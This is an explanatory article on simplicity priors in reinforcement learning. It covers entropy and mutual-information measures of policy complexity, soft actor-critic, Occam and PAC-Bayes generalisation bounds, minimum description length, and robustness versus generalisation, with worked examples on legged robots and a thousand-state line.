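# Simplicity priors and complexity measures for reinforcement learning policies over time

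## What a policy is and what it means for one to be simple

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward scores the outcome. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. Most algorithms judge a policy by reward alone. Some also penalize complexity, in the hope that simple behaviour needs fewer resources to run or survives a change of surroundings better. Such an algorithm contains a simplicity prior, which is a weighting of policies or behaviours, set before the evidence comes in, that favours those with short descriptions. A policy has several aspects that could be described, and even if one has a short description, the others may not.

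### A walking robot

In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) taught the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with two motors per leg, to walk on a real floor. At each time step, the policy receives the motor angles and the body's tilt and rotation speed, and outputs a swing angle and an extension for each leg. The reward rises with forward speed and falls when the last three leg commands imply a large angular acceleration, when the robot pitches too far, or when the front legs extend under the body. An episode, one attempt from start to reset, lasted at most 500 steps. The robot learned to walk in about 400 episodes, or roughly two hours.

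The standard formal model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a probability distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities for each next state. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Real machines violate this assumption. On the Minitaur, delays and foot contacts meant that the latest sensor reading was not enough to predict what would happen next, so Haarnoja and colleagues built the state out of the current and past five observations and actions.

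A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of action a in state s. Running it for one episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions. The return is the sum of rewards along the trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. Small changes in γ have a large effect on distant rewards. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 5% of its value when γ = 0.97 and 37% when γ = 0.99. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza et al., 2025) found 0.97 helpful for simple walking and 0.99 helpful for imitating long human motions.

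Their reward for a walking humanoid has fewer than ten terms, where earlier designs often had more than twenty. One term penalises rapid changes in the action to smooth the robot's movements. This is a narrow preference for simple behaviour, which the engineers wrote by hand for this kind of machine. A general version needs a unit of complexity that does not depend on the type of machine.

### Counting in bits

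Information theory measures code length in bits. An efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event with probability p, so more likely events get shorter codewords. A fair two-way choice takes 1 bit. If a code's designer predicts one action with probability 0.9 and the alternative with probability 0.1, the first takes 0.15 bits and the second takes 3.32. If those predictions match the true probabilities, the average code length is the entropy, 0.47 bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that entropy matters because it is a lower bound on the average code length needed to communicate samples from the distribution.

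Suppose the robot meets flat ground half the time and a kerb half the time, and can swing its leg low or high. It swings high at a kerb and low on flat ground, each with probability 0.9. High and low swings are then equally common overall, so recording each action takes an average of 1 bit if the terrain is unknown and 0.47 bits if it is known. The difference of 0.53 bits per step is the mutual information between state and action, I(S;A), which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. If the robot swung its leg the same way everywhere, the mutual information would be zero.

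KL divergence measures the price of using the wrong code. At the kerb, a code built for the overall half-and-half frequencies spends 1 bit per action where a code built for kerbs would spend 0.47, so the divergence is again 0.53 bits. In symbols:

- entropy: H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)
- KL divergence: D(π(·|s) ‖ p) = Σ π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) / p(a)]
- mutual information: I(S;A) = the average of D(π(·|s) ‖ p) over the states the agent visits, where p(a) is how often it takes action a overall

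The identity in the last line is why 0.53 appears twice. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Sims, 2026) uses it to turn mutual information into a penalty that can be applied to the agent at each step.

Motors accept a continuous range of commands, so probability densities replace probabilities, and the number of bits needed to record a single command depends on the precision used. KL divergence and mutual information do not depend on that precision. Many papers use natural logarithms, which only rescales the unit.

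### Two claims under one razor

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simpler of two candidates that do equally well. Applied to policies, it combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that simple policies take less computation to run, and the other is that they are more likely to work in environments they weren't trained in.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) point out in *Robust Predictable Control* that the mutual information between a function's input and output is closely tied to the energy an ideal physical system needs to compute it. Wu and Sims model reaction time as a fixed delay plus a multiple of the KL divergence between the agent's action distribution in the current state and its overall action distribution, so unusual responses take longer. They chose the constants arbitrarily and did not fit the model to human data, so their model only proposes this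 link. On ordinary hardware, lower mutual information may not reduce computation at all, because a neural network performs the same multiplications at every step whether or not its output varies.

The more ambitious claim is that simple policies are more likely to work outside their training environment. Eysenbach and colleagues argue for it with the example of a car that keeps to its lane. The camera delivers millions of bits, but the task needs only the few that locate the car relative to the lane. An agent that relies on more of them risks overfitting to accidents of its training environment. Because this argument is about overfitting, it does not require the world itself to be simple.

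Critics doubt that the word "simple" is precise enough to support such claims. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that simplicity is well defined for comparing how much computation algorithms need, but finds its broader relevance to decision making unclear. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) adds that some of the arguments for simplicity in artificial intelligence arose from these computational concerns and were not claims that a simpler model is more likely to be true. Both quote a 2025 argument by Sterkenburg, who uses statistical learning theory to defend Occam's razor without assuming that the best hypothesis is simple. The complaint about vagueness is fair when someone praises "simple policies" without naming a measure of simplicity, and can be resolved by naming one.

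### Four things that can be simple

One candidate is the policy's written description. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines policy description length as the smallest number of bits that encodes the policy within a chosen class of codes. The length depends on the class. If any computer program counts as a description, the length of the shortest one is called the Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi and colleagues explain that switching programming languages changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the object being described. For a small controller, that constant can be larger than the rest of the length. If the description is instead a list of network weights, its length is the number of weights times the bits per weight, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) lists among the standard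 measures.

The other candidates concern behaviour. The mapping from state to action is simple if the action changes little from one state to another, which I(S;A) measures. The stream of observations is simple to the agent if the agent needs few new bits from it, either because the agent ignores most of what it senses or because it could have predicted those observations. The stream of actions is simple if it repeats or follows a pattern, like the alternating steps of a walk. The natural measure for streams with such structure is the entropy rate, the average number of new bits per step given the past.

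Four imaginary controllers for the robot show how far these measures can disagree.

| Controller | Written description | Dependence of action on state | New bits needed from observations | Action stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg commands from a pseudorandom number generator | Short | None | None | Looks random |
| "Lift the foot as high as the next stone", on rubble | Short | Strong | Many | Irregular |
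| The same rule on a staircase of alternating low and high steps, with a memory | Short | Strong | Few after the first steps | Repetitive |
| Large network whose output never changes | Long, as stored | None | None | Constant |

According to a theorem in *The Beautiful Deception* (2025), if a deterministic program generates a sequence from a starting number, the seed, then the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of the seed plus the length of the program plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. A pseudorandom controller could therefore make a robot twitch for a year from a 256-bit seed. If the generator is cryptographically strong, no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can predict the next twitch noticeably better than by guessing. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) calls this combination of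 high entropy and a short underlying program apparent randomness, and contrasts it with true randomness, where no short program exists. For truly random sources, the Kolmogorov complexity per symbol tends to the entropy of the source, according to a theorem in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026). The two measures differ only when the sequence has structure that the observer cannot find. Compression programs cannot find this structure either, so an agent penalized by compressed length is penalized for pseudorandom twitches as if they were truly random.

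Networks with nearly constant output do occur in practice. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, deliberately start training legged robots from a network whose average action stays close to the default standing pose in every state. All of the network's weights still have to be stored. For scale, the Minitaur's policy network had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the 65,536 weights between those layers alone take up about 2.1 million bits at 32 bits each. Training can also make part of a policy's output constant. Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, report a simulated walker that held one of its actuators at a constant value.

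### Reward minus complexity

Whichever measure a designer picks, the training objective usually has the form that Saanum and colleagues write down. The agent maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − α Cₜ ) ]

where E is the average over trajectories, r the reward, Cₜ the complexity cost at step t, and α the complexity weight, the amount of reward the agent gives up per unit of complexity. With α = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning. With α = 0.1 and a cost in bits, a response that takes 3 bits must bring in at least 0.3 of extra reward, now or later, to be worth making. With a very large α the robot settles into whatever behaviour is cheapest to describe, even if that means standing still.

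Because the complexity penalty is inside the sum, the agent is penalised for future complexity as well as present complexity. It can therefore reduce its total penalty by moving to states where acting is easier. For example, a driver who leaves a longer gap to the car ahead can watch it less closely. Eysenbach and colleagues express the same trade-off as a constraint, maximising reward subject to a cap on the bits per episode. Their algorithm adjusts the penalty per bit during training until the agent stays within the cap. A cap is easier to interpret than a penalty per bit, since the same α has a stronger effect in a task with small rewards.

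Several later algorithms extend soft actor-critic (SAC), which *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced and Haarnoja and colleagues refined later the same year. SAC sets Cₜ = log π(aₜ|sₜ), which rewards the policy for keeping its entropy high. One network, the actor, outputs a distribution over actions, typically a bell curve for each motor. Two other networks, the critics, each estimate Q(s,a), the penalised return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The agent stores every transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay pool, and the algorithm repeatedly draws transitions from the pool at random. For each one, it samples a fresh action a′ for the next state s′ and moves both critics towards the target r + γ[min Q(s′,a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]. Here min Q is the lower of the two critics' estimates, which counteracts a tendency to overestimate. In the target, these estimates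 come from slowly updated copies of the critics, which keeps the target steady. The algorithm then adjusts the actor to lower α log π(a|s) − min Q(s,a). Finally, it tunes α, called the temperature in the SAC literature, raising it when the policy's entropy falls below a set level and lowering it when the entropy exceeds that level.

SAC encourages random action, but it also favours simple policies if simplicity is measured with a code based on a uniform prior, under which every action is equally likely. Saanum and colleagues read SAC as keeping the policy close to this prior, so the agent is penalised for each bit by which its choice of action departs from a uniformly random one. This penalty does not favour a regular gait over an erratic one.

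SAC was still in use as of May 2026, although it was not the usual choice for legged robots. Sabatini and colleagues describe proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discards its data after each update, as the de facto standard for these robots, and report that a modified SAC closes the performance gap. Seo and colleagues use a SAC variant to train humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics card, and *FastDSAC* (2026) runs policies from another maximum-entropy method on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid.

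### Generalisation and robustness

Generalisation is how well an agent performs in environments or tasks that it did not train on but that fall within the intended range. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) formalise this in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using contexts. A context is a seed or list of parameters that specifies one environment and stays constant through an episode. The designer trains the agent on one set of contexts and tests it on another, with no further learning allowed. In the Procgen suite of video games, for example, the agent trains on 200 levels of a game and is then tested on the full distribution of levels. The generalisation gap is the training return minus the test return.

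Robustness is performance when something disturbs the training environment. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) trains policies for a pole-balancing task only in the undisturbed environment, then alters the actions, the force or the pole's length at evaluation. The disturbances in *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) include noise of 1% to 4% on the actions, pushes of 5 and 10 newtons to the torso, and gravity at 110%. How to interpret such a test depends on what the policy encountered in training. Seo and colleagues push their humanoids every few seconds and vary friction and mass throughout training, so a push at test time is not a new kind of disturbance for those robots.

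Papers use "robustness" and "generalisation" inconsistently. Kirk and colleagues treat worst-case robust reinforcement learning as a sub-problem of generalisation, while *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) treats robustness and generalisation as separate properties. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a trial on 1,000 unseen grid layouts a generalisation test and a trial of a two-legged walker on unfamiliar terrain a robustness test. The Minitaur trained on flat ground and then managed a slope, wooden blocks and a flight of steps, which could count as either generalisation or robustness.

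The distinction between robustness and generalisation matters here because simplicity affects them differently. A robot that ignores its camera is immune to camera noise but will still trip on a staircase. A robot that has learned to walk on a thousand terrains may cope with a new one but fall over when its tilt sensor starts to drift. Training for robustness or generalisation can also damage the other. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) found that when disturbances were of a more natural kind, ordinarily trained policies were more robust than those trained against worst-case disturbances. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites Korkmaz's work as also finding that policies with certified robustness generalise worse than ordinary ones. One author's results are weak evidence for a general law,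 but they are enough to show that neither test can replace the other.

Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on the gap alone, since a policy that acts at random is likely to score about equally badly in training and testing, which gives a gap near zero. This mistake is easy to make with simplicity penalties. Wu and Sims trained agents on sequences of 20 related grid worlds and found that a heavier penalty reduced both the drop in return after each switch and the return the agents finally reached in each world. At the heaviest penalties, return even rose across a switch, which Wu and Sims attribute to agents not having finished learning the previous world.

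## Why a short description should predict good performance on new environments

Training algorithms keep the policies that score well on the training environments. Part of such a score may be luck, and the more policies an algorithm can choose from, the more luck is likely to have contributed to the best score. There are few short descriptions, so an algorithm that only considers policies with short descriptions has fewer chances to pick one that scored well by luck. The Occam bound turns this idea into a guarantee, using one fact about averages and one about codes.

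### Deriving the Occam bound

Suppose a designer draws n training environments independently from the intended range and scales returns to lie between 0 and 1. Let J(π) be the true return of policy π, its average over the whole range, and let Ĵ(π) be its average over the n training environments. For one policy chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance of a flattering sample:

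P( Ĵ(π) − J(π) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

With n = 1,000, a given policy has at most a 0.7% chance of looking at least 0.05 better than it is, but in a search through a million policies, several thousand could look that much better by luck.

To cover all policies at once, the designer fixes a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Let L(π) be the length of π's codeword in bits. By Kraft's inequality, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) review in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, the sum of 2⁻ᴸ over all policies is at most 1. This is because a codeword of L bits rules out every longer string that starts with it, a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the total, and these fractions cannot add up to more than the whole. So at most 2ᵏ policies can have codewords of k bits or fewer.

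The designer now accepts a total risk δ of being wrong and gives each policy a share of it, δ·2⁻ᴸ. Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality equal to that share and solving for ε gives the policy's margin of error. Because the shares add up to at most δ, the following holds for every policy simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ:

J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − √[ (L(π) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

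The square-root term accounts for the chance that a policy did well on the training environments by luck. It grows with the description length and shrinks as the number of training environments increases. Since the bound holds for every policy, it holds for whichever one the training algorithm selects.

### A thousand states on a line

For example, an agent might be at one of 1,000 positions on a line, with two actions, left and right. Each environment places it at a random position and gives a return of 1 for the correct move and 0 for the wrong one. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰¹.

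The designer's code starts with one bit that distinguishes threshold rules from lookup tables. A threshold rule uses one action up to some cut point and the other action beyond it. It needs 10 more bits to pick one of 1,001 cut points and 1 bit for which action comes first, so 12 in total. A lookup table lists the action at every position and takes 1,001 bits. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives these figures:

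| Policy | Description length | Allowance | Guaranteed return after a perfect training score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 12 bits | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Lookup table | 1,001 bits | 0.59 | 0.41 |

A threshold rule that is right only half the time in training has a slightly better guarantee than a table with a perfect training score. The table would need about 62,000 training environments to bring its allowance down to the threshold rule's.

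These guarantees are pessimistic because they have to hold for every possible distribution of environments. A thousand random draws miss about 37% of the positions, so a table that copied the correct move wherever it saw one and guessed elsewhere would have a true return of about 0.82, twice its guaranteed value.

The number of states matters much less for the threshold rule than for the table. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* points out that in one dimension, a finite set of switching points completely determines such a policy. On a line with a million positions, the threshold rule takes 22 bits to describe and has an allowance of 0.10. The table's allowance is about 19, which is useless for a return that cannot fall below 0.

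### Minimum description length

The minimum description length (MDL) principle treats learning as writing a message in two parts. The first part describes a hypothesis, and the second describes the data in a code built from that hypothesis. The best hypothesis makes the whole message shortest, so a more complicated hypothesis is better only if it saves more bits in the second part than it adds to the first.

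Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use this principle in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* to predict what a neural network will learn. Apart from a constant, the expected length of the message is

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits that describe model p, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the KL divergence per example between the true label probabilities and the model's. The first term is a fixed cost and the second grows with N, so an ideal compressor moves to more complex models as data accumulate.

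The Occam bound implies a similar trade-off. In the example on the line, one more bit of description widens the allowance by about 0.0023 for a threshold rule and 0.0003 for a lookup table, and both figures shrink as n grows. Choosing the policy with the best guarantee therefore means maximising return minus a complexity penalty whose weight depends on the amount of data and on how complex the policy already is.

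Yang and colleagues tested whether description length tracks performance on new data in image classification. They encoded the training labels in blocks, using a network trained on the earlier blocks to encode each one, and then subtracted the code length under the final network. The difference, called the regret, is the number of extra bits needed because the network was still learning. Across 540 networks trained on the CIFAR-10 image set, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, compared with 0.08 for an estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training data. The correlation for the regret was similarly strong across 99 networks on CIFAR-100, although three badly underfitted networks had a negative regret, which cannot be a description length. These results are good evidence that a measure of this kind can predict the gap for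 image classifiers, but they do not show that shortening the description shrinks the gap, and policies raise additional problems.

The shortest adequate description can also generalise poorly. Marty and colleagues give the example of sorting bird photographs into water birds and land birds. The background is easier to describe than the bird, so with little data an ideal compressor uses the background. With more data, it switches to the bird's features. With still more, it may add intricate clues about where each photograph came from, which fail on photographs from elsewhere. In tests on coloured handwritten digits, they report that networks moved between features as this theory predicts.

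### What the proof takes for granted

The Occam bound covers only new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training environments. If an agent trained only on flat ground, the bound doesn't guarantee its performance on staircases, however short its description.

The designer must also choose the code before seeing the data. Otherwise, anyone could make a memorised table look simple. For example, the table that copied every correct move it saw becomes a threshold rule with a 12-bit code if the positions are renumbered so that all those where it moves left come first. Its allowance then appears to fall from 0.59 to 0.08. But the renumbering depends on the data, and the 12 bits leave out the 8,500 or so needed to describe it. A designer who cannot decide between two codes in advance can still use both by adding one bit that identifies the code.

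The proof does not require the code to match what people find simple. If the designer shuffled the positions at random before training, the bound would still hold for threshold rules in the shuffled order. Those rules would probably score badly in training, so the guarantee would be true but useless. The bound therefore gives no reason to think that the world favours simple policies. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses or environments are more likely. It criticises Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of universal intelligence, which gives simple environments more weight, for relying on that belief. The criticism does not apply to the Occam bound, which does not assume this.

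The bound also requires independent samples, and the steps of a trajectory are not independent. A robot that is off balance now will probably still be off balance a moment later. Counting each environment as one sample avoids this problem. If a designer ran 500 steps in each of 1,000 environments and mistakenly set n = 500,000, the lookup table's allowance would appear to be 0.03.

A policy affects which states it visits, whereas every candidate image classifier can be scored on one fixed set of labelled pictures. The returns that earlier policies collected during training are therefore not the final policy's return, so the designer has to run the final policy again in the same n environments or reweight the old trajectories. If the training algorithm picks environments in response to the agent's progress, as a curriculum does, the environments are no longer independent draws and the proof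 fails.

Designers who can sample new environments have a simpler option. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) take a finished policy, sample tasks independently and run the policy several times in each. They use the results to compute a lower bound on the probability that the policy will reach a chosen level of performance in the next task. The bound accounts for the limited number of tasks and of runs in each. In a small grid world where tasks differ in how often the agent slips, they used 250 tasks with 1,000 runs each.

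The guarantee from testing on fresh environments does not depend on description length, because the policy is fixed before the tasks are sampled. On the line, 1,000 fresh environments would give an allowance of 0.04 for any policy, including the lookup table, so testing gives a better guarantee than measuring simplicity. The Occam bound is more useful for deciding what to optimise during training, when each new test would otherwise need new environments.

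### Replacing code length with KL divergence

The Occam bound is too loose to be useful for a neural network stored at full precision. The Minitaur's hidden-layer weights take up 2.1 million bits, so reducing the allowance to 0.1 would require about 73 million training environments. Yet many of those bits hardly matter, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the robot's gait unchanged.

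PAC-Bayes bounds take advantage of this. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, the designer fixes a prior μ, which is a probability distribution over network weights. Training then produces another distribution ρ, the posterior, and the agent acts with weights drawn from it. For independent returns between 0 and 1 and any positive number κ chosen in advance, the following holds for every ρ simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ:

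average true return ≥ average training return − [KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(1/δ)] / κ − κ/(8n)

With the best κ, the last two terms combine into √[ (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ], which is the Occam allowance with the KL divergence in place of L ln 2. But κ cannot depend on the data, so usable bounds are slightly looser.

If the posterior puts all its probability on a single policy to which the prior gave probability 2⁻ᴸ, the KL divergence is exactly L ln 2. If it is spread, in proportion to the prior, over a region of weights that holds 2⁻¹² of the prior's probability, the divergence is 12 ln 2, the same as for a 12-bit code. By this measure, a policy is simple if a large share of the prior's probability lies on weights that perform well, whatever the size of the network. Other bounds use an agent's bitrate or the description length of a dictionary of reusable skills. Later sections cover these bounds and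 the algorithms that use them.

### A PAC-Bayes bound for trajectories

Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, derive a bound for data whose steps depend on each other. With T trajectories of H steps and rewards between 0 and R, their allowance is

√[ (R²(1 − γ²ᴴ) / (T(1 − γ²))) · τ · (KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(√2/δ)) ]

The new quantity, τ, is based on the mixing time, the number of steps it takes for the agent's state to become nearly independent of where it started. The proof first bounds how much the average return could change if one step of one trajectory were different. At step h, this change is at most γʰ⁻¹R/T, and adding up the squares of these bounds gives the fraction in the formula. A version of McDiarmid's inequality for Markov chains then limits the gap between training return and true return, with τ accounting for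 the dependence between steps. The usual PAC-Bayes argument extends the result to every posterior.

According to Zitouni and colleagues, the number of samples needed grows with (1 − γ)⁻¹ under their bound, compared with (1 − γ)⁻⁴ under an earlier one. At γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 100 million.

Their algorithm, PB-SAC, adds the bound to soft actor-critic. The posterior is a bell curve for each weight, centred on the actor's current value. Most of the time, the actor and critics train as usual, and to explore, the agent samples several policies from the posterior and follows the one that the critic rates highest. Every 20,000 steps, the algorithm does the following:

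1. It collects fresh trajectories with the current policy, 100 of them with 500 steps each, and estimates the mixing time from how quickly rewards stop being correlated.
2. It adjusts the posterior to improve the guaranteed return on part of these trajectories. To judge policies that did not produce the data, it gives more weight to trajectories that those policies would have been more likely to produce.
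3. It computes a certificate, the guaranteed return, on the remaining trajectories.
4. It freezes the actor while the critics adjust to 256 policies sampled from the new posterior. Without this step, performance dropped after every update and then slowly recovered.

Zitouni and colleagues trained PB-SAC on four simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d, for a million steps each. Its returns were competitive with those of ordinary SAC. The certificates tightened during training, and on HalfCheetah they became informative within 100,000 steps. PB-SAC outperformed SAC on a version of Ant with very delayed rewards.

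These results show that a PAC-Bayes bound can be used in training without ruining performance, but they are weak evidence that simplicity predicts good performance on new environments. The certificates cover new trajectories in the same environment, not environments with different terrain or physics. Since the algorithm computes each certificate on trajectories it did not use to adjust the posterior, a plain test-set bound with no KL term would also work. Good certificates therefore do not show that a small KL divergence made the policies reliable.

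The certificates also depend on an estimated mixing time, and they are overconfident if that estimate is too low. Zitouni and colleagues use the largest of several estimates and also tried fixed values from 1 to 1,000. Across that range, the allowance grows about 32-fold if the KL divergence stays the same. The trajectory weights are another weak point. Zitouni and colleagues prove that capping large weights can only make the certificate more cautious, but their implementation normalises the weights instead. Normalising can increase a weight, so the proof does not automatically apply.

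### Choosing a description language

The length of a description is meaningful only relative to the language it is written in. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) stress in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that which models count as simple always depends on the encoding. Counting parameters instead does not solve this problem, and they give the example of the family of sine curves sin(αx), which has one parameter, α, but can fit data so flexibly that its capacity, as learning theory defines it, is infinite.

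The choice of language can still be reasonable, because designers can base it on what they know about the task. For many problems in inventory control and queueing, mathematicians have proved that the best policy is a threshold rule. A language that gives threshold rules short descriptions suits those problems, but it would be a poor choice for a task in which the right action alternates from one position to the next.

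No description language helps in every environment. According to one of the "no free lunch" theorems that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, every learning algorithm does badly on some distribution of data. Suppose a coin toss had decided the correct move at each position on the line. Training would then provide no information about the positions it missed, and any learner would be right about half the time there. A preference for threshold rules would make performance worse, since even the best of them would be right little more than half the time overall, while the copied table would still reach 0.82. The Occam bound would still hold, because it limits only the difference between training return and true return, not how high either will be.

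If all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tables were equally likely to be correct, the correct one would almost never have a short description, since at most one table in 1,024 can have a code of 990 bits or fewer. A preference for simple policies can therefore help only if the correct tables for real problems are not uniformly random.

### Simple classes and simple individuals

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that recent accounts of deep learning rely on a classical theorem that does not support them. The theorem is about classes of models. A class has low capacity if it cannot fit arbitrary data. Training performance is guaranteed to carry over to new data, whatever the distribution, if and only if the class has finite capacity. The individual models do not have to be simple, so a small set of complex models gets the same guarantee as an equally small set of simple ones.

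Deep networks often perform well without meeting this condition. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues found that standard image networks could fit random labels almost perfectly, so the class of networks that training can reach is not simple. Yet when trained on the real labels, the same networks did well on new images. A popular explanation is that training picks a simple network from the many that fit the data, where "simple" might mean small weights, a smooth function or low Kolmogorov complexity. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links such properties of an individual model to performance on new data as firmly as existing theorems link the capacity of a class to it. They think the word "simplicity" makes an unproved assumption look like an established principle.

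The Occam bound is not the missing theorem, even though L(π) is a property of a single policy. A policy with a 12-bit code has a small allowance only because at most 4,096 policies can have codes that short. If the designer had given the short codewords to randomly chosen tables, those tables would have the small allowance that the threshold rules have now. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related point about PAC-Bayes bounds for compressed networks. These bounds are tight only when the networks that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which depends on the learning problem.

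The practical case for simple policies largely survives this objection, though the objection describes the mathematics fairly. The designer does not have to assume that a good short policy exists, because training will show whether one does. If a 12-bit rule scores 0.95 on 1,000 training environments, its true return is at least 0.87 with 95% confidence, no matter what the world is like. The objection is stronger as a point about explanation, since the bound does not explain why any short policy should score 0.95.

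Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible explanations without endorsing any. One is that the world itself is simple, which they find hard to believe as such a general claim. Another is that people create simple patterns when they collect and organise data. A more modest explanation is that particular domains have their own regularities, as Batterman and Woodward argued in 2025 for photographs. The second explanation is especially plausible in reinforcement learning, because engineers write the simulators, select the observations and design the rewards. However, an environment with a short description may have no good policy with a short description. For example, nobody has written a page of instructions for playing chess well, although the rules fit on a page.

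The objection also has less force against agents with an explicit complexity penalty. Classical theory supports trading some fit to the training data for simplicity, provided that the penalty reflects the capacity of the model's class. An agent that gives up return for a shorter code, in a language fixed beforehand, makes this kind of trade. The objection applies fully to a network that happens to come out simple without being penalized for complexity, and to any penalty on a quantity that nobody has linked to the number of competing policies.

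## Measuring complexity one action at a time

In the Occam bound, a policy's complexity is the length of its code. Most algorithms that trade reward against simplicity instead compute a penalty for each action as the agent takes it, by comparing the action's probability under the policy with its probability under a prior over single actions. Two older families of these algorithms differ only in that prior.

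### A fixed prior and a learned one

Maximum-entropy methods such as soft actor-critic use the cost log π(a|s). Mutual-information methods use log π(a|s) − log p(a) and learn the overall action frequencies p(a) during training. Saanum and colleagues write both as special cases of the complexity cost Cₜ.

If there are N actions and the prior is uniform, so that p(a) = 1/N, the second penalty becomes log π(a|s) + log N, which is the first penalty plus a constant. The constant does not change which policy is best when all episodes have the same length. If the agent can end an episode early, it can, because it is added at every step.

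On average, the cost under a uniform prior has two parts:

average of log₂ [π(a|s) / (1/N)] = I(S;A) + D(p ‖ uniform)

The agent pays for letting its actions depend on the state, and it also pays for preferring some actions to others overall. A learned prior removes the second charge. The robot that meets flat ground and kerbs equally often shows the difference:

| Behaviour | Bits per step, uniform prior | Bits per step, learned prior |
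|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Always swings low | 1 | 0 |
| Makes the correct swing 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Always makes the correct swing | 1 | 1 |

Coin-tossing has zero complexity under these measures, although recording its outcomes takes 1 bit per step. The measures track how far the agent steers its actions away from the prior, without counting the random numbers it uses. Under a uniform prior, a robot that never changes its swing is as complex as one that responds perfectly to the terrain. Mutual information ranks the unchanging robot as simpler than the responsive one, but no simpler than the coin-tosser.

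Neither measure tracks description length. On the line with 1,000 positions, a threshold rule with its cut point in the middle has a mutual information of 1 bit. So does a lookup table that moves left at 500 scattered positions, although its code is more than 80 times as long. A low value on either measure therefore does not by itself give a policy any guarantee under the Occam bound.

### The optimal rule for a single decision

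Suppose the agent sees a state, acts once and receives the reward r(s,a). Let β = 1/α, so that a high β means cheap complexity. If the prior is fixed, an algorithm can solve each state separately by choosing the probabilities π(a|s) that maximise

Σ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − (1/β) ln( π(a|s) / p(a) ) ]

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, solve this with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a|s) to zero gives

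r(s,a) − (1/β) [ ln( π(a|s) / p(a) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0

Rearranging shows that π(a|s) is proportional to p(a) exp(β r(s,a)), and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π(a|s) = p(a) exp(β r(s,a)) / Σ_b p(b) exp(β r(s,b))

The agent weights each action's prior probability, p(a), by the exponential of the action's reward. If the prior is uniform, p(a) cancels and leaves the softmax rule, a standard way to choose actions at random while favouring those with higher rewards.

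A learned prior must also match the policy's overall action frequencies, because those frequencies minimise the average KL divergence. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds a matching pair by alternately computing the policy from the prior and the prior from the policy. Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that this converges to an optimal policy, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of rounds. The starting policy must give every action some probability, because the rule multiplies by p(a) and an action with zero probability would stay at zero.

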